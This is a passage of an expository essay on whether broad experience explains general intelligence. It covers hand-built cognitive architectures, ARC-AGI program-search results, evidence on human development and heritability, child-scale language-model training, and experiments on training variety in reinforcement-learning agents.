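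So a very large amount of hand-written knowledge was not enough, which counts against the simplest version of the view that hand-built systems only needed more knowledge. But Cyc was not a complete test of that view, because it was mainly a store of knowledge with a program for drawing inferences. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that it was not claimed to have general intelligence, although another survey had listed it as an architecture for that purpose. Its history does not show what an architecture like Soar, with several kinds of memory and learning, could have done with 30 million assertions. Rosenbloom judges that cognitive systems that draw on large collections of facts get part of the way towards the coverage of language models.

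Some of the missing knowledge may also have been impossible to write down. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words. Cyc's developers had the same difficulty with everyday knowledge, since they could write that noses are usually visible, but nobody can write down how they recognise a nose.

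### Starting with an empty memory

The psychologist Niels Taatgen criticised cognitive architectures from inside the field in *Cognitive Architectures: Innate or Learned?*, presented at a 2017 symposium on the Common Model held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He argues that designers treat the architecture as what a person is born with and everything else as learned content. But a new model starts with an empty memory, while almost any interesting task requires years of earlier learning, so the researcher adds whatever knowledge makes that model work. Two models in the same architecture may then be incompatible, and the field ends up with separate small theories, the problem Newell had complained about in psychology.

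Starting a model with an empty memory causes the most difficulty for abilities that children develop relatively late, such as language and social understanding. Taatgen considers these very hard to model this way because they depend on so much other knowledge, but he thinks the field has to face the problem if it wants to make new advances.

Taatgen does not think more knowledge alone would be enough, since he also criticizes how these architectures learn. ACT-R and Soar both build new rules from existing ones, and neither includes an account of where the first rules came from. He proposes learning at several levels, each supplying parts for the one above. The lowest levels would learn slowly from many repetitions, as neural networks do. At the highest level, a person or machine could put together a new task after a single instruction.

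Taatgen illustrates the top level with an experiment in which people receive a new instruction on every trial. An instruction might be "same", "sweet" and "left index", followed by the words "grape" and "apple". The participant has to decide whether the answer to "is it sweet?" is the same for both foods and, if so, press a button with the left index finger. Each of the instruction's three positions has four possible words, which makes 64 tasks, and people can do one they have never seen before. His model does this by combining ready-made pieces for comparing two answers, checking an attribute and pressing with a finger.

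Once it has the pieces, the model can carry out a new combination without practice. But Taatgen supplied the pieces himself, including one specifically for reading this experiment's instructions. The model therefore supports the claim that quick learning depends on a stock of reusable pieces, but it doesn't show how a machine could acquire them. Rosie's lessons had a similar limit, since they helped with later games only where those games shared the same definitions.

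### Architectures that learned from large amounts of data

Some cognitive architectures learn their content rather than having it written by hand. *The CHREST Architecture of Cognition*, by Gobet and Lane, describes one that learns patterns, or chunks, from realistic material. When CHREST looks at a chess position, it sorts the position through a branching network of stored patterns. If the position fits the pattern at the end of a branch, CHREST adds detail to that pattern; otherwise, it adds a new branch. The learned patterns then guide where its simulated eye looks next.

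To simulate a grandmaster's memory, CHREST acquired more than 300,000 chunks by scanning games between masters. The architecture takes 8 seconds to learn each chunk, so this represents at least 2.4 million seconds, or about 670 hours, of simulated study. CHREST also predicted that strong players would remember randomly scattered pieces slightly better than weak players, because a larger memory holds more patterns that can turn up by chance. Psychologists had believed that strong players had an advantage only with real positions, but a new look at the earlier studies and further experiments confirmed the prediction.

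MOSAIC, a variant of CHREST, learned from what parents said to their children during play. It reproduced errors that young children make, such as "her do it" for "she does it". The same program did this in six languages, including English, Dutch and the Mayan language Q'anjobalan, with only the parents' speech changed. MOSAIC is therefore an exception to the second premise of the argument from experience, that hand-built architectures do not learn from the kind of experience people have. Its results also suggest that an architecture can begin to learn language from an empty memory, although reproducing early grammatical errors is far from understanding a conversation.

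Soar has also handled large amounts of learned content. A program has to check at every step which of its rules apply, and if this takes longer as rules are added, each thing it learns slows it down. Robert Doorenbos's 1993 paper "Matching 100,000 learned rules" showed that a better matching method could largely avoid this. But Rosenbloom points out that even a single rule can become too slow to match, and that architectures that search through possibilities need further knowledge to keep the search short.

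These cases make it unlikely that designed architectures stayed narrow because they could not store or learn enough. But their training experience was large without being varied. CHREST learned chess from chess games, MOSAIC learned early grammar from parents' speech, and what one learned did not help the other. CHUMP, a chess program in the same family, played at a fairly low level even though it had learned to associate patterns with moves. Gobet and Lane say that CHREST does not yet show fully general intelligence. Testing whether broad experience would make such an architecture general would require it to learn from many kinds of material in one memory.

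### AlexNot: structure with very little experience

The ARC-AGI puzzles need no language or school learning, so researchers can use them to examine the mechanisms with most of the knowledge left out. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Nicky Case and Nora Danger tested how far a program could get on the puzzles without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for a short piece of code that turns each example's first grid into its second.

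AlexNot selects code that compresses the examples. If the blue cells move down one step in every pair, for example, "move blue down one" takes a few symbols and works for all the pairs, whereas listing the colours in just one 20 by 20 output grid takes 400 entries. Code that is both short and accurate has probably captured the rule. AlexNot finds such code by evolutionary search, repeatedly changing candidate programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the elementary ideas about objects and number that the puzzles assume, guide the choice of changes.

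The program solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, or 13.33 percent. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the three best private scores in the 2025 competition, which ARC Prize lists as 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 percent at about $0.20 per puzzle. Those entries cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle, but the scores come from different sets of puzzles. Anyone writing a program can study the public puzzles but not the private ones. A third, semi-private set is used for the live leaderboard on the competition site Kaggle (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, 2026).

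Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53 percent on the leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 27.64 percent there, according to IntuitionLabs. The table lists the three sets separately.

| System | Public set (%) | Semi-private leaderboard (%) | Private set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33 | – | – |
| NVARC | – | 27.64 | 24.0 |
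| AlexNot with NVARC | – | 31.53 | – |

AlexNot added 3.9 percentage points on the leaderboard, which is four or five puzzles out of 120. The gain is encouraging for combinations of the two methods, but NVARC's own score differed by almost as much, 3.6 points, between the two hidden sets of puzzles. AlexNot's score has no exact counterpart in the table, and its private score could be lower if the detectors happen to suit puzzles that its makers could see.

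Even with this reservation, a system with no broad experience learned some unfamiliar rules from a handful of examples, using very few resources. This is evidence that designed search and good priors can produce some of the efficient learning that Chollet has in mind. Not every designed structure does so well. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) describes a system inspired by theories of human thought that solved only 3.5 percent of the evaluation puzzles in the easier first version of the corpus.

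AlexNot is much weaker evidence about general intelligence as a whole. According to Faisal, the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on the private set, so AlexNot's result is low by current standards even on puzzles that suit it. The puzzles also leave out the problem that Cyc failed to solve, because they require only a few priors as background knowledge, and AlexNot's makers could write those in. Case and Danger presented a separate version, AlexNot-ODE, for recovering equations from measurements in physics and business. They see the project as a demonstration that symbolic reasoning can contribute something, and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

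A system that scores low without broad experience may also lack something else. Faisal reports that a small neural network, with 76 million connection strengths and trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard, beating AlexNot and NVARC together. Within this narrow field, a better way of learning accounted for much of the difference.

### Small budgets and the price of knowledge

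Designers can also blame a lack of money. In 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, Lenat had 54 employees and sold services to pay for work on Cyc. The project's 2,000 person-years over 33 years come to about 60 people at a time. Small university teams built most other architectures, and the field's effort was split among hundreds of designs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that the average project was about 15 years old and that only a third had released their code, so newcomers often had to rebuild the basic parts. Nobody knows what the field could have produced with the billions that companies now spend on language models.

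But neural networks were out of favour for a long time too. According to Transformer, hand-coded rules had displaced them as the leading approach to AI by 1971. Neural networks got their present budgets after they had begun to work well, so some of the difference in funding is a result of the difference in performance.

Extra money would also have bought less for hand-built systems than for language models, which learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. Even with more funding, Cyc's staff would have had to write most of its knowledge themselves. At $7 per assertion, ten times as much knowledge would have cost roughly ten times as much, and the staff would have had to keep the new assertions consistent with a growing number of old ones.

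Some mechanisms in designed architectures worked well once they had enough material to work on. The kitchen robot from the previous section could check and use goals as soon as GPT-3 supplied them, and CHREST filled a large memory when it had enough chess games. The weakest mechanisms were those for acquiring knowledge, such as vision, understanding ordinary language, and learning from raw material that no researcher had prepared. Too little knowledge therefore best explains why hand-built systems were narrow at any given time, and the lack of good ways to acquire it explains why they stayed narrow for decades. A larger budget might have helped designers build better ways of learning, but spending it on more rules would have left the main problem unsolved.

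## How much human intelligence depends on experience

The argument from broad experience starts with the claim that people are generally intelligent because they have learned from so many kinds of situation. A direct test would raise two groups of children with equal amounts of experience, one varied and one monotonous, and compare them as adults. Because this would be unethical, researchers have instead studied children who missed something that nearly all children get, and children whose ordinary upbringings differed somewhat. The first kind of study can show whether deprivation lowers intelligence, and the second whether differences within the ordinary range affect it. Even if deprivation lowers intelligence a lot, adding to an ordinary upbringing may not raise it by a similar amount.

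### Children in Romanian institutions

The strongest evidence on severe deprivation comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomised trial with 136 children living in Romanian institutions. The children were 22 months old on average when the researchers randomly assigned them to foster families or to "care as usual", which typically meant more time in an institution. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the researchers built and funded a network of foster families.

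*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the IQ scores of 95 of these children at age 18, and of 40 young Romanians who had never lived in an institution.

| Group | Average IQ at 18 |
|---|---|
| Never in an institution | 94.8 |
| Foster care | 73.5 |
| Care as usual | 64.7 |

The project chose at random which children went to foster families, so the 9-point difference between the last two groups is probably an effect of foster care. The difference remained almost 14 years after the project stopped running the foster homes. The larger gap between both groups and the other young people is harder to interpret because children did not enter institutions at random. Those who did enter them may also have had worse nutrition or less care before birth.

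A family offers a child more conversation and variety than an institution does, but also more affection and security. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of early caregiving could account for 49 percent of the effect on IQ, and the security of the child's attachment for 71 percent. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added together. A secure child may explore more and so get broader experience, but the trial did not test this. The trial shows that a human brain needs a reasonably normal childhood to develop normal intelligence, but not how much this depends on breadth of experience.

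### Children without a language

Some children miss only one kind of experience. A deaf child whose hearing parents don't sign may have a loving home and see everything other children see, but have no language to learn. Such children show the effects of missing language more clearly than the case of Genie, a girl in California whose father kept her isolated until she was 13. She later learned many words but never ordinary grammar. But she had also suffered years of abuse and malnutrition, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the lack of language.

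Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi (2002) compared two groups of deaf adults who had started to learn American Sign Language at school, in late childhood or adolescence. One group had learned to speak before losing their hearing. The other had been deaf from birth and had known hardly any language before learning to sign. After decades of signing, the first group understood complex sentences much better. The benefit of early experience with a spoken language had therefore clearly transferred to a very different, signed one.

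A lack of language can also affect abilities that seem to have little to do with it. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and communicated with gestures of their own. They earned money at jobs and lived among people who count. Yet when they had to lay out as many objects as they saw, they were reliable only up to three. With larger sets they came close but often missed the exact number. Apparently, seeing other people deal with quantities every day was not enough to teach them exact numbers without a list of number words.

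Nicaraguan Sign Language also provides evidence for inborn structure. When schools for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in the late 1970s, the pupils combined their home gestures into a shared system. Younger children who joined later turned it into a full language with more regular grammar than the older pupils used, so they added structure that was missing from their experience. But they needed a community to do this, since adults who had grown up without other signers did not invent a complete language alone.

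### More experience within a normal upbringing

Schooling is the best-studied way of adding to the experience of a normal childhood. People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests. Schooling may raise their scores, or people with higher scores may stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates, covering 615,812 people, from studies that used three designs to try to separate these explanations.

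| Comparison | Datasets | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with more or less education, allowing for their test scores in youth | 10 | 1.2 |
| People whom a change in the law did or did not keep at school longer | 12 | 2.1 |
| Children born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school | 20 | 5.2 |

One of the legal changes took place in Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in some districts before others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how this let researchers compare young men from districts with and without the reform, using the tests that more than 100,000 of them took on entering military service. The researchers estimated that each additional year of school raised scores by 3.7 points.

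The largest of the three averages should be treated with the most caution. It comes from children aged about ten, and many of their tests covered school subjects such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether it lasted into adulthood. The smallest average may be too high, because a test in youth measures ability imperfectly and some of the apparent effect of education may be ability that the first test missed. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* found a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for this.

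The overall finding that schooling raises test scores is solid, however, and in the first two designs the gains were still measurable decades later. Most of the studies tested particular abilities separately, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether school improves general ability or a collection of skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined this in Scottish people who had taken a test at 11 and took others at about 70. More education was associated with better specific skills, but there was no sign that it also improved general ability. If that is typical, school improves particular skills without making people much better at other things.

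A year of school adds both experience and variety, so it doesn't test breadth alone either. A Swedish study comes somewhat closer. It compared brothers from 436 families in which the biological parents raised one brother and adoptive parents raised another. The adoptive parents were usually better educated, and the brothers they raised scored about 4 IQ points higher at ages 18 to 20. The University of Virginia's *IQ of Children in Better-Educated Households is Higher, Study Indicates* notes that educated parents talk more at the dinner table, read more stories and take their children to museums more often. Educated parents also tend to have more money and live in different neighbourhoods.

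These differences are small compared with the 30-point gap between the Romanian children in usual care and those who had never lived in an institution, even if experience explains only part of that gap. This suggests that almost any ordinary childhood provides most of the experience that the measured abilities require. Additional breadth may still be useful, because an IQ test ranks people of the same age on a limited set of problems and does not measure whether someone has learned to sail, keep accounts or repair engines.

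### What heritability measures

Studies of twins seem to leave less room for experience. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. Identical twins have the same genes, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, then a simple estimate is

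heritability = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

*The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly from childhood* (Haworth, Wright and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier studies in which test scores had an average correlation of 0.86 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.52, meaning that about half of the differences in ability in those samples were associated with genetic differences. In the paper's own data on 11,000 twin pairs from four countries, heritability rose from 41 percent at age 9 to 55 percent at 12 and 66 percent at 17.

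The heritability of intelligence increases with age, even though people accumulate different experiences as they get older. Haworth and colleagues suggest that children increasingly choose their own experiences, partly according to their genes. A girl who finds reading easy reads more, which makes her better at it, and her parents buy her more books. In *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013) found that after about age 8 the increase came mostly from early genetic influences growing larger, which is what such a feedback loop would produce. Genes would then have much of their effect through experience, but heritability estimates would count that effect as genetic.

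Estimates also depend on the method and the test. The psychologist Bouchard puts the heritability of IQ at about 0.80 from age 18 to 20 onward. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the complete genomes of 347,630 British people and estimated heritability at 0.33 for a short reasoning test. Comparing relatives in the same database gave an estimate of 0.41.

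*Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), the Minnesota study of identical twins raised apart, linked about 70 percent of the variance in IQ to genes. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, objects that the researchers left out the IQ correlations of their comparison group, fraternal twins also raised apart. Figures published later showed no statistically significant difference between the IQ correlations of the two kinds of twin.

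The homes of separated twins can also be quite similar. Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant collected all the published cases with enough detail about schooling, which came to 87 identical pairs. *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the average IQ difference was 5.8 points for the 52 pairs with similar schooling, about the same as for identical twins raised together. It was 12.1 points for the 25 pairs with somewhat different schooling and 15.1 for the 10 pairs whose schooling differed most. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and some twins may have stayed at school longer because they were already doing better.

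Even a heritability of 0.80 would mean only that genetic differences account for 80 percent of the variation in a group's scores, not that 80 percent of each person's intelligence comes from genes. Almost everyone in these samples had a family, heard a language and went to school, and something that everyone has cannot explain the differences between them. If a country gave all its children the same schooling, the heritability of their scores would rise because one source of differences would be gone, but the children would need school as much as before. So high heritability is compatible with the first premise of the argument from experience, but it counts against the claim that people differ in intelligence mainly because some have had broader experience than others.

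### What infants and newborn chicks can do

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants are born with "core knowledge", a few systems for dealing with things like objects, living agents, number and the shape of places. The ARC-AGI puzzles rely on much the same prior knowledge.

Infants look longer at what they find new or surprising, which lets researchers test what they perceive. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the moving ends for a single object. But when Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a similar test in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if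 they had seen two separate pieces. The change over the first four months could come from learning or from the visual system maturing.

The evidence on number starts earlier in life. Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues (2009) played sequences of 4 or 12 syllables to babies in their first days of life. The babies looked longer at pictures in which the number of shapes matched the number of sounds. They can hardly have learned in a few days that sounds and shapes can match in number. But this sense of number is only approximate, and the Nicaraguan adults who were unsure of numbers above three show that it falls far short of arithmetic.

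Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick has ever seen. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they encounter and later approach it. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara (1995) raised chicks with a triangle partly hidden behind a bar. The chicks later preferred a complete triangle to one with a piece missing where the bar had been. So chicks, unlike newborn babies, fill in the hidden part of an object with almost no practice.

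Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks in boxes where the only object they saw was on a screen, shown from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could later recognise it from new angles. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023) recreated the box in a video game engine and trained a neural network on what a simulated chick would have seen there. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects, but it passed the same recognition test. This weakened the case that the chicks' knowledge of objects was built in, because an animal may succeed after very little experience by learning quickly from it. To show that knowledge is inborn, researchers also need to show that a general learner couldn't have picked it up from the same input.

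Chicks also show that knowing about objects from birth does not lead to general intelligence. A human environment is not enough for another species either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their son for nine months. She responded to many spoken phrases but never said a word, perhaps partly because of her throat and mouth. Still, no chimpanzee raised by humans has learned to think at a human level.

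### Why people learn from few examples

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman use such findings to explain why people need so little practice at new tasks. They argue that people come to a task with "start-up software", an early understanding of how objects move and what other agents want. People use this understanding to build a causal model of the situation, and they assemble new ideas from parts they already have.

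Lake and colleagues' main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. A DeepMind neural network practised for about 924 hours, while a professional game tester practised for two. The network played for about 462 times as long but scored less than a tenth as much. Later versions came close to the human score, but they also needed hundreds of hours. They add that a person could immediately pursue a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the network would have to train again for each one.

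Handwriting is another example. After seeing a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet once, people can try to pick out another copy of it from 20 letters, and they are wrong about 4.5 percent of the time. A program that Lake and two colleagues published in 2015 was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, far less often than the neural networks they tested. Its designers built in the idea that people write letters as a series of pen strokes. The program then learned from other alphabets which strokes are common and how they combine, so its priors were partly designed and partly learned.

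Lake and colleagues' argument concerns what a learner needs before it starts on a task. They say it does not depend on whether these ingredients are inborn or learned early in life, though people often cite the paper as a case for inborn knowledge. The commentaries published with the paper mostly discussed where the ingredients come from.

Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind agreed with the list of ingredients but wanted machines to build their own models, with as little hand-engineering as possible. They pointed out that many real-world problems have no ready-made model to build in. McClelland and three colleagues argued that a neural network could acquire reusable prior knowledge by learning, and that committing to explicit building blocks has drawbacks. Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau accepted that children share the start-up software but thought that Lake and colleagues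 had neglected the "software updates" children get from their culture.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a simple video game with ladders, keys and spikes. They replaced the recognisable pictures with meaningless patches and kept the rules the same. Players took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered one. So adults do not learn games from scratch, and a comparison that counts only the two hours they spent playing Frostbite leaves out most of their relevant experience. But because adults have had decades to learn about ladders and keys, this experiment cannot separate what they learned from what they inherited.

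### A child's data and a language model's

Children hear far less language than large language models are trained on. The organisers of BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, assume that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion English words.

Child by age ten: 10 × (2 to 7 million) = 20 to 70 million words

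Language model: 15 trillion × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words

With 45 million words for the child, the middle of the range, the model gets about 250,000 times as much. Even if someone talked to the child at 150 words a minute for twelve hours every day, the total by age ten would be

150 × 60 × 12 × 3,650 ≈ 394 million words

and the model would still have almost 30,000 times as much. A person who spoke at that rate day and night would need about 140,000 years to get through the model's training text.

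This compares the inputs of learners that end up knowing different things. The model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and it can pass exams that no ten-year-old could. The figures still show that people can acquire a working language from far fewer words than developers train their models on.

The child also gets information from other sources, including sight. Yann LeCun, whose modular design was discussed earlier, estimates that each of the two million nerve fibres from the eyes carries about one byte per second. A child who is awake twelve hours a day for ten years sees for about 158 million seconds, and so takes in roughly 300 trillion bytes. Llama 3's training text comes to about 60 trillion bytes, at about four bytes per token. By this measure, the child has five times as much data as the model. But one moment of vision looks much like the next, so a byte from the eye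 usually adds less information than a byte of text. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so people can become generally intelligent without sight.

Acting on the world may matter more to learning than the number of bytes taken in. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a striped drum. One kitten walked, and its harness moved a small carriage in which the other rode, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements by sight. The one that rode did not put out its paws properly when it approached a surface, although it recovered after moving about freely for some time. A child can also act to get information it lacks, for example by dropping a spoon to see what happens or asking what a word means. Nothing a language model does during pretraining changes the text it receives.

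BabyLM tests what models can learn from smaller amounts of text. Its main tracks allow up to 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), a call for entries, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Most of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

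The results are better than many linguists would once have predicted. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first competition that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) finds that such models still generally do worse than people on tests of grammar. Making the text more like what children hear has had mixed effects.

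Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the amounts of text are comparable to what a child hears. Models may now go through the text ten times, so 100 million words become a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had defended repetition by saying that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues see no justification for treating remembering as equivalent to rereading. Speech to children made up only about 10 percent of the training text for the second competition's winner, and much of the rest was educational web pages and computer-generated textbooks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules also do not limit computation.

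Hearing sentences may not be enough to learn how English forms questions. To turn "the boy who has eaten can go" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front and say "can the boy who has eaten go?" A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "has the boy who eaten can go?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of neural network on 9.6 million words of conversations with children. The behavior of both fit the wrong rule better than the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children avoid such mistakes because they have inborn constraints on the grammars they consider. The experiment is compatible with that explanation, but also with children getting help from knowing what the sentences mean, which the networks had no way to learn.

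Even if a model trained on the data children receive matched their performance, that would not prove that experience is sufficient. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data the result depends mainly on the model's inductive bias, meaning the influences on what it learns other than the data, such as its architecture and training algorithm. Success with a smaller training set is therefore more informative about the model's inductive bias.

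Cameras on children's heads allow a similar test with both sight and sound. Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) used 61 hours of video from one Australian child aged 6 to 25 months, about 1 percent of his waking hours. Their network learned which words went with which images from 37,500 utterances and 600,000 frames, without built-in rules for learning words. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the matching picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These pictures came from the same child's videos, and the network did less well on pictures of unfamiliar examples of the objects. BabyView, a larger collection that Bria Long and colleagues described in 2024, began with 493 hours from many children. Models trained on it improved with more video but recognised objects less well than models trained on images that people had selected.

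A general learning method can learn the meanings of some common nouns and a good deal of grammar from the kind of data a child gets, but no model has yet come close to a ten-year-old's overall abilities from a ten-year-old's experience.

### Evolution and culture as earlier experience

Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, offers a way to fit these findings together in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He starts from the fact that a person has well under a million hours to learn everything. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger could be killed before learning to do it. Developers can usually give a machine more data, but people can't get more time, so people need good inductive biases. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as equivalent to pretraining. On this view, a language model does in one long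 process what people do in two stages, first through evolution and then within a lifetime.

The learner that predicted coin tosses shows how the stages work together. It could make sensible predictions after ten tosses of a new coin because it had already seen many other coins. In humans, ancestors had most of the earlier experience, and a child inherits expectations shaped by it. On this view, Spelke's findings about infants are compatible with the argument from experience, since inborn knowledge of objects also came from contact with objects, through natural selection on earlier generations.

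Evolution is only partly comparable to pretraining. Pretraining adjusts every connection in a network directly, but the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring in detail, so evolution must have supplied compact biases and ways of learning. Evolution also could not have prepared people specifically for recent inventions such as writing, which is only about 5,000 years old. Yet most children can learn to read in a few years.

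Culture fills much of that gap. Griffiths explains teaching, language and writing as ways around the fact that people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. A teacher gives a pupil the most useful examples instead of leaving the pupil to find them by chance, and a Go player can study games played over many lifetimes.

Understanding numbers depends on evolution, culture and personal experience. Babies have an approximate sense of quantity from the start, probably as a result of evolution. Counting words are a cultural invention, and the Nicaraguan adults who never learned them could only estimate quantities above three. Children also need personal experience, usually a year or more of practice, to learn what the counting words mean.

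The designers of a machine could replace what evolution supplied by building in equivalent priors, or by letting the machine learn them from far more data than a person gets. We cannot use evidence about people to choose between these approaches, but it weakens the inference that because people learn from broad experience, a simple learner with broad experience will become like a person. Culture is less of a problem for language models because much of it is in their training text.

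### How general are people?

All of this assumes that people are generally intelligent. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) questions how far that is true. He argues that human expertise is an archipelago of many separate skills with only weak connections between them.

His first evidence is a well-known experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before trying the problem, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army and sending small groups along different roads. In one version of the experiment, only 3 out of 15 people found the solution without being told that the story was relevant. With a hint to use the story, everyone found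 the solution in one version, and 76 percent found at least part of it in another.

Experts are not much better than other people outside their own specialities. Kilov reports that neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and that radiologists, who spend their days searching X-rays, have no advantage at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt to new rules. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices with a new tax law. Kilov thinks experts seem flexible mainly because they have seen so many cases that what looks new to other people is familiar to them. He accepts that some ideas, such as the inverse square law in physics, carry over between distant subjects, but considers this rare.

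Kilov concludes that if people with such brittle skills count as intelligent, a machine made of millions of specialised modules could count as generally intelligent. This would support the case for modular systems and change the explanation of why broad experience matters. People would be widely competent because they had practised many things, and learning one skill would help little with the others. That fits the finding that school improved specific skills.

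However, the evidence that human intelligence depends on experience is stronger for competence than for learning. A neurologist who reads a heart trace badly today could retrain as a cardiologist, with less practice than a network needs to learn Frostbite. Gick and Holyoak's participants could use the story once they knew it was relevant, so their main difficulty was noticing the connection. Early language helped deaf adults learn a second language in a different medium. A person's skills may be separate, but one brain learns them all within a lifetime, from much less data than present machines use. A machine with millions of ready-made modules could have a similar range of skills without that ability to learn, like Chollet's lookup table.

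## Whether broader training makes AI systems more general

Engineers can test whether varied experience makes a machine more intelligent, through a kind of experiment that nobody can run on children. They can train several copies of the same system, vary how many kinds of situation each copy encounters, and test them all on situations that none has encountered. The comparison isolates the effect of variety only if every copy gets the same amount of training, because more varied training sets are usually also larger.

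### Game levels and generated tasks

In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI ran such an experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. For each game, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Every agent practised for 200 million steps, so agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often. Agents with few levels did well on those levels but badly on new ones. Agents typically needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to cope with new ones, and as many as 10,000 to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also improved scores on the training levels, although the agents had less practice at each.

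Thousands of training levels can still share a feature that affects what an agent learns. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player runs to the right and picks up a coin at the far end. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level, because getting the coin and reaching the right-hand wall had always gone together in training. Agents did this much less often when the researchers had placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

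Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) tested something close to the earlier example of the narrow and broad coin learners. They gave a transformer a series of number problems that all followed one hidden rule,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

and the network had to predict each y from the examples before it. A task is one choice of the eight weights. The researchers varied how many different tasks appeared in training but kept the total number of training sequences the same. With few tasks, the network behaved as if no other rules existed, like the learner that had met only two kinds of coin. At around 2¹⁴ tasks, or about 16,000, it began to handle rules it had never seen nearly as well as the standard statistical method for such problems. Sutton doubts that the usual training algorithm favours solutions that generalise. In this case it did, since a network that had stuck to the list of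 training tasks would have fitted the training data slightly better.

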